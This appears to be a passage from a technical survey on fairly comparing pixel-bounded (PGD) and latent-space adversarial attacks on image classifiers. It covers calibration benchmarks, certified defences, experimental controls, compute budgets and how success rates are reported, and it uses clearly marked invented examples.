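In the final stage, people compared each successful image with its original. Five people voted on whether the meaning had changed, and the image scored zero if a majority thought it had. Otherwise, its score was the average of five people's quality ratings, divided by 5. A team's total was the sum of its images' scores. The printed quality scale runs from 1 for the best images to 5 for the worst, which would give worse images higher scores, so the organisers presumably reversed it.

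Pixel-bounded attacks did well, and none of the top five teams searched a latent space. Liu, Zhang and Zhang won with an ℓ∞ attack that adapted ε to each image, from 4/255 to 64/255. The fourth- and fifth-placed teams also used ℓ∞ bounds, of 32/255 and 16/255. The automatic scoring formula may have influenced which methods reached the final, since the fourth-placed team chose ℓ∞ noise partly for its higher machine score.

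The winners scored 2,210 with an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, which implies a success rate of about 78%. The fourth-placed team fooled the models on 95.5% of images but scored only 1,816, which implies an average quality of about 1.9. Both averages count images that lost their meaning as zero. Fooling the models on 4,000 images with a quality of 2 earns 1,600 points, the same as fooling them on 2,000 images with a quality of 4. If the organisers had given more weight to success, the fourth-placed team could have beaten the winners with the same images and ratings.

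## Calibrating distortion sizes by attack strength

Experimenters can also match attacks without human viewers or a shared distance measure, by choosing sizes at which a reference defence has about the same accuracy. The reference is usually a classifier adversarially trained against each attack. For example, the best classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise has 66.9% accuracy at a bound of 8 pixel levels, and the best one trained on artificial fog has 68.4% at a fog setting of 2,048. These settings count as roughly equal in strength, though one is a pixel bound and the other is a parameter of a fog generator.

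*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduced this procedure in 2019, and a 2020 revision named the benchmark ImageNet-UA. Its purpose is to test defences against attacks that their designers didn't train on. The images come from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and the reference classifiers are all ResNet-50 networks. Three of the eight attacks bound the pixels in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. The other five bound something else:

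- JPEG changes the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image.
- Elastic warps the image by moving pixels, and ε limits the movement before a smoothing step.
- Fog, Snow and Gabor add fog, snowflakes or patterned noise, and ε limits the parameters that generate them.

Each of these five attacks searches over numbers other than pixel values, as latent attacks do, but without a generative model. Each attack's ε therefore has its own unit.

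### Choosing six sizes

The calibration of an attack A has four steps:

1. Find a smallest size, ε_min, so mild that a classifier trained against it is about as accurate under attack as an ordinary classifier is on clean images.
2. Keep doubling ε until a trained classifier's accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognise the images. This gives the largest size, ε_max.
3. Train classifiers against A throughout this range. For each size, record the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), which is the best accuracy any of them achieves under attack at that size.
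4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values best match those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. The best match has the smallest sum of absolute differences.

The classifier that performs best at a given ε was usually trained with a maximum perturbation size larger than ε. Training draws the size of each perturbation at random between 0 and the maximum, so most training perturbations are smaller than the maximum.

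The calibration uses adversarially trained classifiers because most attacks, with the exception of Elastic, don't show their full strength against undefended ones. An ℓ∞ attack with a bound of 32 levels makes fairly subtle changes to images when the target is undefended, and more obvious ones when the target has been trained against stronger attacks.

Kang, Sun and colleagues publish the calibrated sizes and their ATA values in *advex-uar*, the benchmark's code package. The table gives ATA in percent for four of the attacks, with ε in brackets.

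| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) |
| Gabor | 84.0 (6.25) | 79.8 (12.5) | 79.8 (25) | 66.2 (400) | 44.7 (800) | 14.6 (1,600) |
| Elastic | 85.9 (0.25) | 83.2 (0.5) | 78.1 (2) | 75.6 (4) | 57.0 (8) | 22.5 (16) |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2,048) | 67.9 (4,096) | 64.7 (8,192) |

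The Gabor attack shows why step 4 is needed. Repeatedly doubling the distortion size from 6.25 to 1,600 gives nine sizes, and the procedure drops 50, 100 and 200. ATA falls only from 79.8% to 66.2% between sizes 25 and 400, so keeping all nine would have weighted the test toward easy sizes and made Gabor look weak.

Gabor's ATA values differ from those of the ℓ∞ attack by only 13.5 percentage points in total. For Fog the total is 86.8, mostly from the two largest sizes. At the largest size, a trained classifier still has 64.7% accuracy against Fog, compared with 12.9% against the ℓ∞ attack. Fog presumably made the images unrecognisable before it could defeat the classifiers. The calibrated sizes are therefore equally hard for only some pairs of attacks.

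### The UAR score

The benchmark scores a model M against attack A by its Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A, M) = 100 · [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack at each size. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as classifiers trained on that attack, although it may not have been trained on it. Dividing by ATA also corrects for some of the mismatch in Fog's sizes.

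Suppose a model that wasn't trained against Elastic scores 80%, 74%, 60%, 42%, 15% and 3% at the six Elastic sizes (these accuracies are invented). They sum to 274, and Elastic's ATA values sum to 402.3, so the model's UAR is 100 × 274/402.3, or about 68.

The same model would score 91 on the two smallest sizes alone and 23 on the two largest alone, so a test with only small sizes would suggest that its robustness carries over to Elastic almost completely. Similarly, Elastic's published ATA falls only from 85.9% to 75.6% as ε grows from 0.25 to 4, but then drops to 22.5% by 16. An experimenter who stopped at 4 would mistake Elastic for a mild attack and might conclude that most defences can handle it.

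UAR still gives more weight to the easy sizes, because it divides one sum by another and the easy sizes have the largest accuracies. If we instead divide the invented accuracy by the ATA at each size and average the six ratios, the score falls from 68 to 59.

### Pixel training against the other attacks

The 2020 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports results for 48 adversarially trained models against the eight attacks. It also averages each model's UAR over several unforeseen attacks and calls the result mUAR. A model trained on ℓ∞ noise at ε = 8 had a UAR of 82.6 against the ℓ∞ attack and an mUAR of 42.2. Training at ε = 32 raised the UAR to 88.1 but lowered the mUAR to 31.8, so someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would choose the model that does worse on average against the unforeseen attacks. A model trained on ℓ2 noise at ε = 2,400, which allows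 an RMS change of about 6 levels, had an mUAR of 50.7.

Robustness also transfers poorly in the other direction. The next table gives UAR scores for models trained on ℓ1 noise or on Elastic.

| Training attack | ε | UAR against ℓ∞ | UAR against the training attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 76,500 | 50 | 70 |
| ℓ1 | 153,000 | 54 | 81 |
| ℓ1 | 306,000 | 59 | 87 |
| Elastic | 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic | 4 | 36 | 81 |
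| Elastic | 8 | 31 | 91 |

Training against stronger ℓ1 attacks also improves the ℓ∞ score, while training against stronger Elastic attacks slightly worsens it. More broadly, scores against different pixel norms rise and fall together, so adding a second pixel norm to a test reveals less than adding Elastic or Fog. No model achieved a high UAR against Fog without training on it.

Training on two attacks at once didn't solve the problem at large distortion sizes. Two models trained on both ℓ∞ noise (ε = 8) and Elastic (ε = 4), differing only in random seed, reached about 90% accuracy on attacked training images. On new images under ℓ∞ attack, their accuracy was 35% and 47%, compared with 74% for a model trained on ℓ∞ noise alone.

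### The 2023 revision

The 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, keeps the name ImageNet-UA but drops the calibration. The benchmark now has 19 attacks, none of them bounded in pixel distance, and uses eight for the main score. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain among the eight, and the other four are new. Wood overlays wood-like rings, Glitch shifts colour channels in horizontal bands, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel pixelates parts of the image. Fog is now one of the 11 extra attacks.

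Each attack has a fixed low, medium and high size. The new score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy over the eight main attacks, normally at the medium size. UA2 doesn't divide by ATA, so a low score against one attack could mean the model is weak or the attack is hard for every model. The sizes aren't matched in strength across attacks. One pixel-trained vision transformer kept 52.6% accuracy under medium JPEG and 8.1% under medium Kaleidoscope.

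Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether people could still label the images at the medium size. Raters chose the right label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones on average. For Glitch, the figure was only 80.2%, and raters judged another 16% of its images too corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors under Glitch may therefore be on images that people can't label either.

They recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline because it gives a higher UA2, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. The last column below shows the average without JPEG.

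| Model | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | UA2 without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ | 38.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 10.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on ℓ∞ | 57.1% | 25.8% | 22.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 15.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% |

Without JPEG, the two trained ResNet-50s are almost equal. JPEG probably favours pixel-trained models because its encoding is close to a linear transformation of the pixels, so a small change to the coefficients is also a small change to the image. Even without JPEG, ℓ∞ training raises ResNet-50's average from 1.8% to 10.4%, so some pixel robustness carries over. Most of the gain comes from Wood, Snow and Glitch. Against Kaleidoscope and Gabor, the trained model is almost as vulnerable as the ordinary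 one.

Pixel robustness isn't necessary for a good UA2, however. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness under PGD, yet it scores higher than either trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of images without adversarial training, has the highest score in the table. Its 15.3% under PGD overstated its robustness, since stronger attacks from AutoAttack cut it to 0.0%. Kaufmann and colleagues also use PGD to search for their other attacks, so better searches might lower DINOv2's UA2 too.

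The benchmark leaves out latent attacks that use a GAN or diffusion model. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that are fast, precisely bounded and independent of any generative model, and they consider generative attacks hard to bound. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence on whether adversarial training in pixel space helps against these latent attacks.

### Changes to a GAN's activations

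Dunn, Hanu and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (2020) using BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet-like pictures. They perturbed the activations inside the generator as well as its input code. Perturbing early activations alters coarse features, such as the shape of a mountain, while perturbing later ones alters fine texture. The attack starts with a small bound on the total ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and raises the bound after each step until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label.

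Dunn and colleagues scaled each neuron's perturbation by the standard deviation of its activations, as Casper and colleagues later tried. Dunn and colleagues also asked a person to label the images and excluded those that had lost their original label. The table gives the average size of a successful perturbation, and larger values indicate a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
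|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

In their abstract, Dunn and colleagues call pixel training "counterproductive" against these perturbations, but their table supports that only for the first six layers. In those layers, the pixel-trained ResNet-50s fail at perturbations about a third as large as those that defeat the ordinary one. They withstand perturbations 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary one does in the last six layers, and more than eight times as large when every layer is perturbed. Dunn and colleagues suggest that pixel training makes a classifier rely less on texture and more on coarse features, which leaves it more vulnerable when those features change.

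The ordinary ResNet-50 is a better comparison than EfficientNet for isolating the effect of pixel training. EfficientNet makes pixel training look less useful because it matches the pixel-trained ResNet-50s in two columns without any adversarial training, but it also differs from them in design, training data and clean accuracy.

These results also help explain why Buzhinsky and colleagues found that training with noise made a face classifier no more robust in latent distance. They perturbed only the generator's input code, which mainly controls coarse features. Pixel training seems to help against latent attacks that make fine changes, but to give little or no protection against those that make coarse ones. On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues found that it helped against fine changes and made no difference against coarse ones.

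The sizes in the table are comparable only within a column, where every classifier is tested with the same generator, layers, starting images and target labels. Dunn and colleagues tell readers to compare results this way. Across a row, a unit of early-layer change can reshape an object, while a unit of late-layer change may barely alter its texture. The ℓ2-trained classifier's sizes of 33 for early layers and 141 for late ones are therefore not evidence that coarse changes fool it more easily. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that even after they scale the sizes, equal ones can look very different to people.

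Comparisons within a column are also imperfect. Leaving out images that lost their labels removes some of the largest perturbations, which probably lowers the averages most for the classifiers that are hardest to fool. The trained classifiers also make more mistakes on clean images, so their averages may cover different images. These effects are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The study has no PGD group and reports no pixel distances for its images, so its results can't be used to rank the latent attack against PGD.

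### Equal strength by construction

Calibration by strength suits comparisons between defences. It lets an experimenter say that a model is 80% as accurate as specialist models against one attack and 30% as accurate against another, without converting the size of a fog distortion into a pixel distance. It can't show which attack is stronger, because the experimenter chose the sizes to make the attacks equally strong.

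Suppose someone calibrates PGD and a latent attack so that the best classifier trained against each attack keeps 60% accuracy under that attack. Reporting a 40% error rate for both attacks would only repeat the calibration target. If a third classifier keeps 50% accuracy under PGD and 30% under the latent attack, it falls short of the specialists by 10 points under PGD and 30 points under the latent attack. Another classifier could show the opposite pattern. With the attacks at equal strength, viewers could also judge which one alters the images more visibly.

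The sizes also depend on the reference model. ImageNet-UA uses the ResNet-50 values even when testing other architectures, so that all scores have the same denominator. A better architecture can therefore raise a model's UAR without any improvement in the defence method. In the 2023 results, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 gave a UA2 of 7.9% with ResNet-50 and 25.8% with ViT-base. Calibrating to the same target accuracy with ViT-base would probably have given larger sizes, though not necessarily by the same factor for every attack.

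*MultiRobustBench* (2023) suggests a definition that doesn't rely on one architecture. It takes a set of models H and measures the strength of an attack P by the lowest error any of them achieves:

s(P) = min over h in H of err(h; P).

If the best model in the set gets 35% of images wrong under one attack and 50% under another, the second attack is stronger at the sizes tested. A larger size would raise the first attack's error rate, so the ranking depends on the sizes chosen. Adding a better model to the set can also change the ranking.

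Calibration also depends on how well each attack searches for damaging perturbations. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient-based search with a random search that tried 1,000 settings per image. Average accuracy was 7.2% under the gradient search and 74.1% under the random one. A poorly optimised attack would therefore seem too weak during calibration and be assigned distortion sizes that are too large. The 2019 version notes that PGD may not find the worst perturbations for Elastic, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

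The largest practical obstacle to calibrating latent attacks is adversarially training the reference models. Each model takes at least 192 GPU-hours to train, and finding the range of distortion sizes for a new attack requires several models. Evaluating one model at one size on ImageNet-100 takes about an hour on a single V100 GPU, so computing a UAR score against an attack with published ATA values takes about six hours.

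Those figures are for attacks that take only 10 search steps per training image, or 30 for Elastic. Dunn and colleagues' search takes roughly a minute per image on the same kind of GPU. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training images, and the reference models see each of them 90 times, so training one model on that attack would take about 195,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand times as long. Diffusion attacks that run many denoising steps per image have the same problem. A shorter search would reduce training time, but the model would train on a weaker attack, and its accuracy might no longer be close to the best a defence could achieve.

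## Designing a comparison for a stated claim

The claim determines what an experimenter should hold equal between PGD and a latent attack. The table lists four common claims and a result that would refute each. "Size" means the distance between the finished image and the original photograph, on one stated measure.

| Claim about the latent attack | Hold equal | Vary | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
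| It finds errors PGD misses | Images, target model, access, compute | The attack, and PGD's ε over a stated range | A well-run PGD fools the model on the same images |
| It is less visible at equal success | Success rate, images, target model | The attack | Viewers notice its changes at least as often as PGD's |
| It transfers better | Surrogate, target models, images, size, compute | The attack | A pixel attack with the same help transfers as well |
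| It defeats defences built for pixel bounds | Images, size, access, compute | The attack, and how the target was trained | PGD does as well at the same size |

### Errors that PGD misses

To test whether a latent attack fools a model on images where a pixel attack fails, the experimenter has to record the outcome of both attacks for every image and list the images on which only the latent attack succeeded. The two success rates aren't enough. If each attack fools the model on 60 of the same 100 images, they may have fooled the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common.

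A claim that a latent attack finds errors PGD misses must state PGD's bound, ε, because PGD can fool almost any model if ε is large enough. The claim may mean that the latent attack finds errors outside that bound. One misclassified image can prove this if its pixel distance from the original exceeds ε and people still give it the original label. The claim may instead mean that PGD failed to find errors inside its bound, which is harder to show because the latent attack must then stay within the same bound.

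PGD would also find a few new errors if it ran again from new random starting points, so the useful measure is how many images the latent attack adds beyond a second PGD run with the same compute. Pixel attacks also miss errors that other pixel attacks find. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of pixel-bounded attacks, and none always matched the smallest perturbations that the whole set found.

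### Lower visibility at equal success

Here the experimenter adjusts both attacks until they fool the model equally often, then shows the images to viewers. Many comparisons use the same pixel bound for both attacks instead. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 transfer attacks at an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, and almost all scored worse than PGD on five measures of image change.

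The result doesn't show that PGD is less visible at equal success. With adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50, PGD fooled a DenseNet-121 on 79.6% of images, while an attack called DI fooled it on 99.0%. PGD would need a larger ε to match that rate, which would make its noise easier to see.

Song and colleagues compared attacks with similar reported success rates. Against one certified MNIST classifier, PGD at ε = 0.31 succeeded 86.0% of the time, close to the 86.6% reported for their latent attack, and they printed digits from both. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 86.6% is the share of images fooling the classifier that kept their intended label.

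Kariyappa and Dia, in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Examples*, ran a pilot study in which people judged 100% of their latent attack's MNIST images semantically sound, compared with 75.2% of PGD's. They don't report PGD's success rate alongside these ratings. A smaller ε for PGD might have closed the gap while lowering its success rate, so the study doesn't settle the claim.

The comparison should match the attacks at several success rates, since an attack that looks cleaner at 30% may look worse at 80%. Viewers should also see both attacks' versions of the same photographs. Otherwise, one attack may look cleaner only because it succeeded on easier images.

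### Better transfer

Plain PGD is a weak baseline for this claim because many pixel attacks add techniques that help examples transfer. One technique averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. DI resizes and pads the copies, and a later attack, VT, adds random noise to them.

Papers on the newer attacks had compared their own method using many copies with DI using only one. With this unequal number of copies, VT beats DI 68.6% to 65.4% when examples are built on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50. When Zhao and colleagues gave both attacks 20 copies, DI won 76.5% to 68.6%. DI, the oldest of the five attacks of this type that they tested, also beat the other three.

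The same problem affects latent attacks. Shaar and colleagues gained 8 percentage points from random resizing and cropping. A pixel attack should use the same transformations before anyone attributes the latent attack's lead to the latent space.

The stopping rule also affects how well an attack transfers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found that transfer attacks fool the surrogate on nearly every image almost at once, while success on the target keeps rising for many more steps. An attack that stops at its first success on the surrogate would therefore transfer less well than if it continued. But Zhao and colleagues found that attacks using momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients, levelled off within 10 steps and sometimes got worse afterwards.

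It is safest to plot transfer against the number of steps for each attack, then choose the stopping point on models not used in the final test. Liu and colleagues choose each image's ε this way, so a fixed-ε attack compared with theirs should get the same extra steps and validation model.

### Defences built for pixel bounds

Testing this claim requires at least two target models, one with ordinary training and one with the defence. Zhao and colleagues tested their attacks on both kinds. All the attacks in the table used ResNet-50 as the base surrogate and kept perturbations within 16/255.

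| Attack | Errors, ordinary DenseNet-121 | Errors, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 79.6% | 22.1% |
| DI | 99.0% | 22.9% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 23.4% |
| RFA | 77.7% | 62.0% |

Testing these attacks on only the ordinary model or only the adversarially trained one would give a misleading ranking. GAPF, which trains a network to generate perturbations, is the strongest on the ordinary model, but it raises the adversarially trained model's error rate by only about one percentage point, and PGD doesn't raise it at all. RFA is the weakest on the ordinary model but by far the strongest on the adversarially trained one, probably because it builds its examples on an adversarially trained surrogate.

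Certified defences need more care because they come with a proof. A certificate of radius r for an image x guarantees that the model gives the same label to every image within distance r of x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes such a certificate as sound but not complete, which means that the guarantee always holds when there is a certificate, but the lack of one doesn't prove that some image within distance r gets a different label.

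Randomized smoothing, a common way to get certificates, classifies many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the radius is about 0.5. Because p_A and p_B are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty.

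Several papers say that images outside the certified radius "bypass" certified defences. Song and colleagues use the word in their abstract, and Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, use it for unrestricted attacks in general. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also uses it, though it describes the images as "technically outside the adversarial model". Such images do not invalidate the certificate, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not cover them.

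The classifier they attacked came with a proof that perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 35% of images. PGD, which uses no generative model, fooled it 86.0% of the time at 0.31 per pixel. Exceeding the perturbation size covered by the proof was enough, so the latent attack's success on this classifier is not evidence that latent search is especially good at defeating certificates.

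Kariyappa and Dia report a 97.6% success rate against a certified MNIST defence and say that their latent attack exceeds the certified rates within bounded search regions. They list the defence at ε = 0.1 but the attack at about 1.2. Song and colleagues give a 5.8% limit on attack success for the same kind of defence at ε = 0.1. If the classifiers were comparable, nearly all the successful images must have fallen outside the certified region.

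*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) is the most informative of these papers. Its Shadow Attack changes pixels directly, with no norm bound. The attack penalises rough changes and colour shifts so that a large change still looks natural. It also pushes the model to give the same wrong label to hundreds of noisy copies of the attacked image, so that the defence certifies that label.

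In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 and the attacked version had one of 0.24. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that both certificates remain technically correct. The two certified regions have different labels, so they can't overlap, and the images must be at least 0.13 + 0.24 = 0.37 apart in ℓ2.

They also say that attacked images got larger radii than natural ones on average. That was true at all four noise levels on CIFAR-10, but at only one of three on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.47 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.61 to 0.38 on ImageNet. They tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

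The Shadow Attack shows that a certificate doesn't prove a label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. Their example is a classifier that always returns the same label with a confidence of 0.75, which would certify every image and mislabel most of them. If the attacker is limited to the certified radius, however, the certificate guarantees that the attack hasn't changed the model's answer.

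To test a latent attack against a certified model, the experimenter should measure each successful image's distance from the original in the norm the certificate uses. There should be essentially no successes inside the certified radius, and any there point to a bug or a mismatch in pixel scales. For successes outside the radius, the experimenter should check whether PGD does as well at the same distance. Adversarial training, unlike certification, does not prove that a model is robust within a given radius. If a latent attack limited to 8/255 fools an adversarially trained model more often than PGD does at 8/255, the PGD test overestimated the model's robustness.

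### Four controls

A latent attack passes the photograph through an encoder and decoder, moves the latent code, follows a gradient, and often changes the pixels more than PGD is allowed to. The following controls separate these effects.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Encode and decode with no attack | Reconstruction error causes the mistakes |
| Random latent noise of the same size | Any latent change of that size would do |
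| PGD at the ε that gives the same measured distance | The latent attack succeeds only because it changes images more |
| Latent search under a hard pixel bound | The lead comes from the larger set of allowed images, not from a better search |

Some papers already report the control with no attack. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) lists the quality scores of reconstructed clean images above those of its attacks. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) measures how much reconstruction alone changes a classifier's accuracy. Training the autoencoder to preserve the class as well as the data reduced that change by 43% to 82%. The control's result therefore depends on the autoencoder, and each new one needs its own test.

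The control should include every step except the attack. For example, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) encodes an X-ray, adds random noise, removes the noise with guidance from a text prompt and decodes the result. Its control should use the same noise and an ordinary prompt, because encoding and decoding alone would leave out errors caused by the noise and its removal.

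The experimenter should test random latent noise at two sizes. Noise with the same latent norm as the attack usually changes the image much less, because the attack tends to follow directions that the decoder stretches. If this noise rarely fools the model, the reason may be its direction or its smaller effect on the image. The second test should therefore scale the noise up until the noisy images are as far from the originals as the attacked ones. If the attack fools the model and the scaled noise does not, the attack's direction matters.

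For the PGD control, the experimenter should raise ε until PGD's finished images have the same measured distance from the originals as the latent attack's images. If PGD then succeeds as often as the latent attack, a larger change is enough to explain the latent attack's lead at the original ε.

A hard pixel bound is awkward because reconstruction error alone may exceed it, as Shaar and colleagues' would at 8/255. One solution is to add only the attack's own change to the original photograph:

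x' = clip( x + D(z + δ) − D(z) ).

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of the original and within its valid range. When δ = 0, the result is exactly x, so there is no reconstruction error. PGD searches within the same bounds. Kariyappa and Dia start from a similar ℓ∞ limit on the decoded image, but they enforce it only with an ℓ2 penalty in the loss, so their attack can't serve as this control.

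### Equal compute and access

*AttackBench* limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image through the target model, counting forward and backward passes separately. An ordinary PGD step uses one of each, so PGD gets about 1,000 steps. The benchmark keeps the best image found within the limit, whereas many attack libraries return the last one.

It then scores each attack over its whole curve. For each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack defines an ideal attack. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the bound at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves of the tested and ideal attacks, then

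optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

For example, with ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 10 levels, ρε₀ is 9. If A is 5 and A* is 4, the optimality is 4/5, or 80%. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. The benchmark ranks attacks only within one norm, so it does not cover attacks bounded in latent space. The same formula would work for latent attacks if every distance were measured on the finished images.

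Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 90.9% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the passes before the search reached small perturbations. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, and the two used different loss functions.

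*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people should check attack code carefully before using it. A paper that claims to beat "PGD" should therefore name the implementation, the loss, the step rule and the number of restarts. As the APGD case shows, an equal limit on passes can put an attack that uses them inefficiently at a disadvantage, so the paper should also show whether success had levelled off by that limit.

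Attacks that run for the same number of steps may not take the same amount of time. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks for 100 steps each, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch.

The choice of compute budget matters a lot for latent attacks, which also have to run a decoder or a chain of denoising steps. Giving each attack the same number of passes through the target model would ignore the extra computation, while giving each the same running time would allow PGD many more steps or restarts. Reporting results both ways would show whether the ranking depends on this choice.

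Giving two attacks the same access can also reverse their ranking. ODS-RGF attacks a model by sending it queries, and uses surrogate models to choose them. In its published comparison, ODS-RGF needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the Square Attack, which had no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried examples built on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only where those had failed. This combination needed an average of 117 queries and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

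Both PGD and the latent attack should have access to the target's gradients in a white-box test, and neither should in a transfer test. A paper should also list the latent attack's pretrained generator as part of its access, along with the generator's training data.

### Which attempts count

Both attacks should use the same images, chosen before either attack runs and limited to those the target model classifies correctly. The success rate should include every image in its denominator, even those on which an attack fails or crashes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a transfer rate that counts only examples that fooled the source model, although it also gives total error rates. An attack that fools the source on 300 of 1,000 images and the target on 240 of those has a transfer rate of 80%. Another that fools the source on 900 and the target on 450 of those has a transfer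 rate of only 50%, but it produces almost twice as many examples that fool both models.

Images whose true label changed should not count as successes but should stay in the denominator. If an attack fools a model on 80 of 100 images, and people judge that the true label changed in 30 of those 80, its success rate is 50%. Dropping the 30 images altogether would give 50 out of 70, or 71%, which would raise the attack's score because it changed true labels.

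Averaging distance over only the successes is similarly misleading, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images will have a small average. Treating each failure as an infinite distance and reporting the median avoids this, as does plotting the share of all images on which the attack succeeds within each distance.

Testing both attacks on the same images also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on about half of 1,000 images. Only A succeeds on 60 of the images, and only B succeeds on 30. A leads by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points. If each attack had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the interval would have been about −1 to 7 points, and the lead could have been due to chance.

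That interval covers only the variation from the choice of images. Random starts, latent noise and the target model's training also add variation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies prompts that get language models to ignore their safety rules, recommends reporting the variation across repeated complete runs. Without it, a difference in success should be taken to describe only one run. The same rule makes sense for image attacks, and a general claim also needs tests on several target models.

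### Two curves that cross

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter runs PGD and a latent attack on an adversarially trained classifier, using 1,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the resulting image but people still give it the original label. The experimenter measures distance as the RMS difference in pixel values from the original photograph, on the 0–255 scale.

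| Distance of up to | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 20% | 0% |
| 4 levels | 40% | 12% |
| 6 levels | 54% | 38% |
| 8 levels | 62% | 60% |
| 10 levels | 66% | 74% |
| 12 levels | 68% | 82% |

A paper that tested only at 4 levels would report that PGD's success rate is 28 percentage points higher than the latent attack's, while one that tested only at 12 levels would report that it is 14 points lower. Comparing the distance each attack needs to reach the same success rate doesn't remove the problem, because the ranking then depends on the rate chosen. To fool the classifier on 40% of images, PGD needs 4 levels and the latent attack just over 6. To reach 68%, PGD needs 12 levels and the latent attack just over 9.

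If we average over the curves, the ranking still depends on the range we choose. Between 2 and 12 levels, PGD has the higher average success rate, at about 53% compared with 45% for the latent attack. Between 8 and 12 levels, the latent attack is ahead, with an average of about 73% compared with 66% for PGD.

The controls help explain the shape of the curves. If encoding and decoding alone change the photographs by about 3 levels, they use most of a 4-level budget before the latent attack adds its own change. Adding only that change to the original photograph might improve the attack's results at small distances. Viewers' judgments could also alter the comparison. If viewers notice half of PGD's changes at 4 levels and half of the latent attack's at 8, the latent attack leads by 60% to 40% at equal visibility.

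With an uncertainty of 3 points on each difference, the experimenter could report that PGD fools this classifier more often than the latent attack within 6 levels, but less often within 10 or 12. The test can't show which attack is stronger within 8 levels. The latent attack is also stronger when viewers notice half of each attack's changes.

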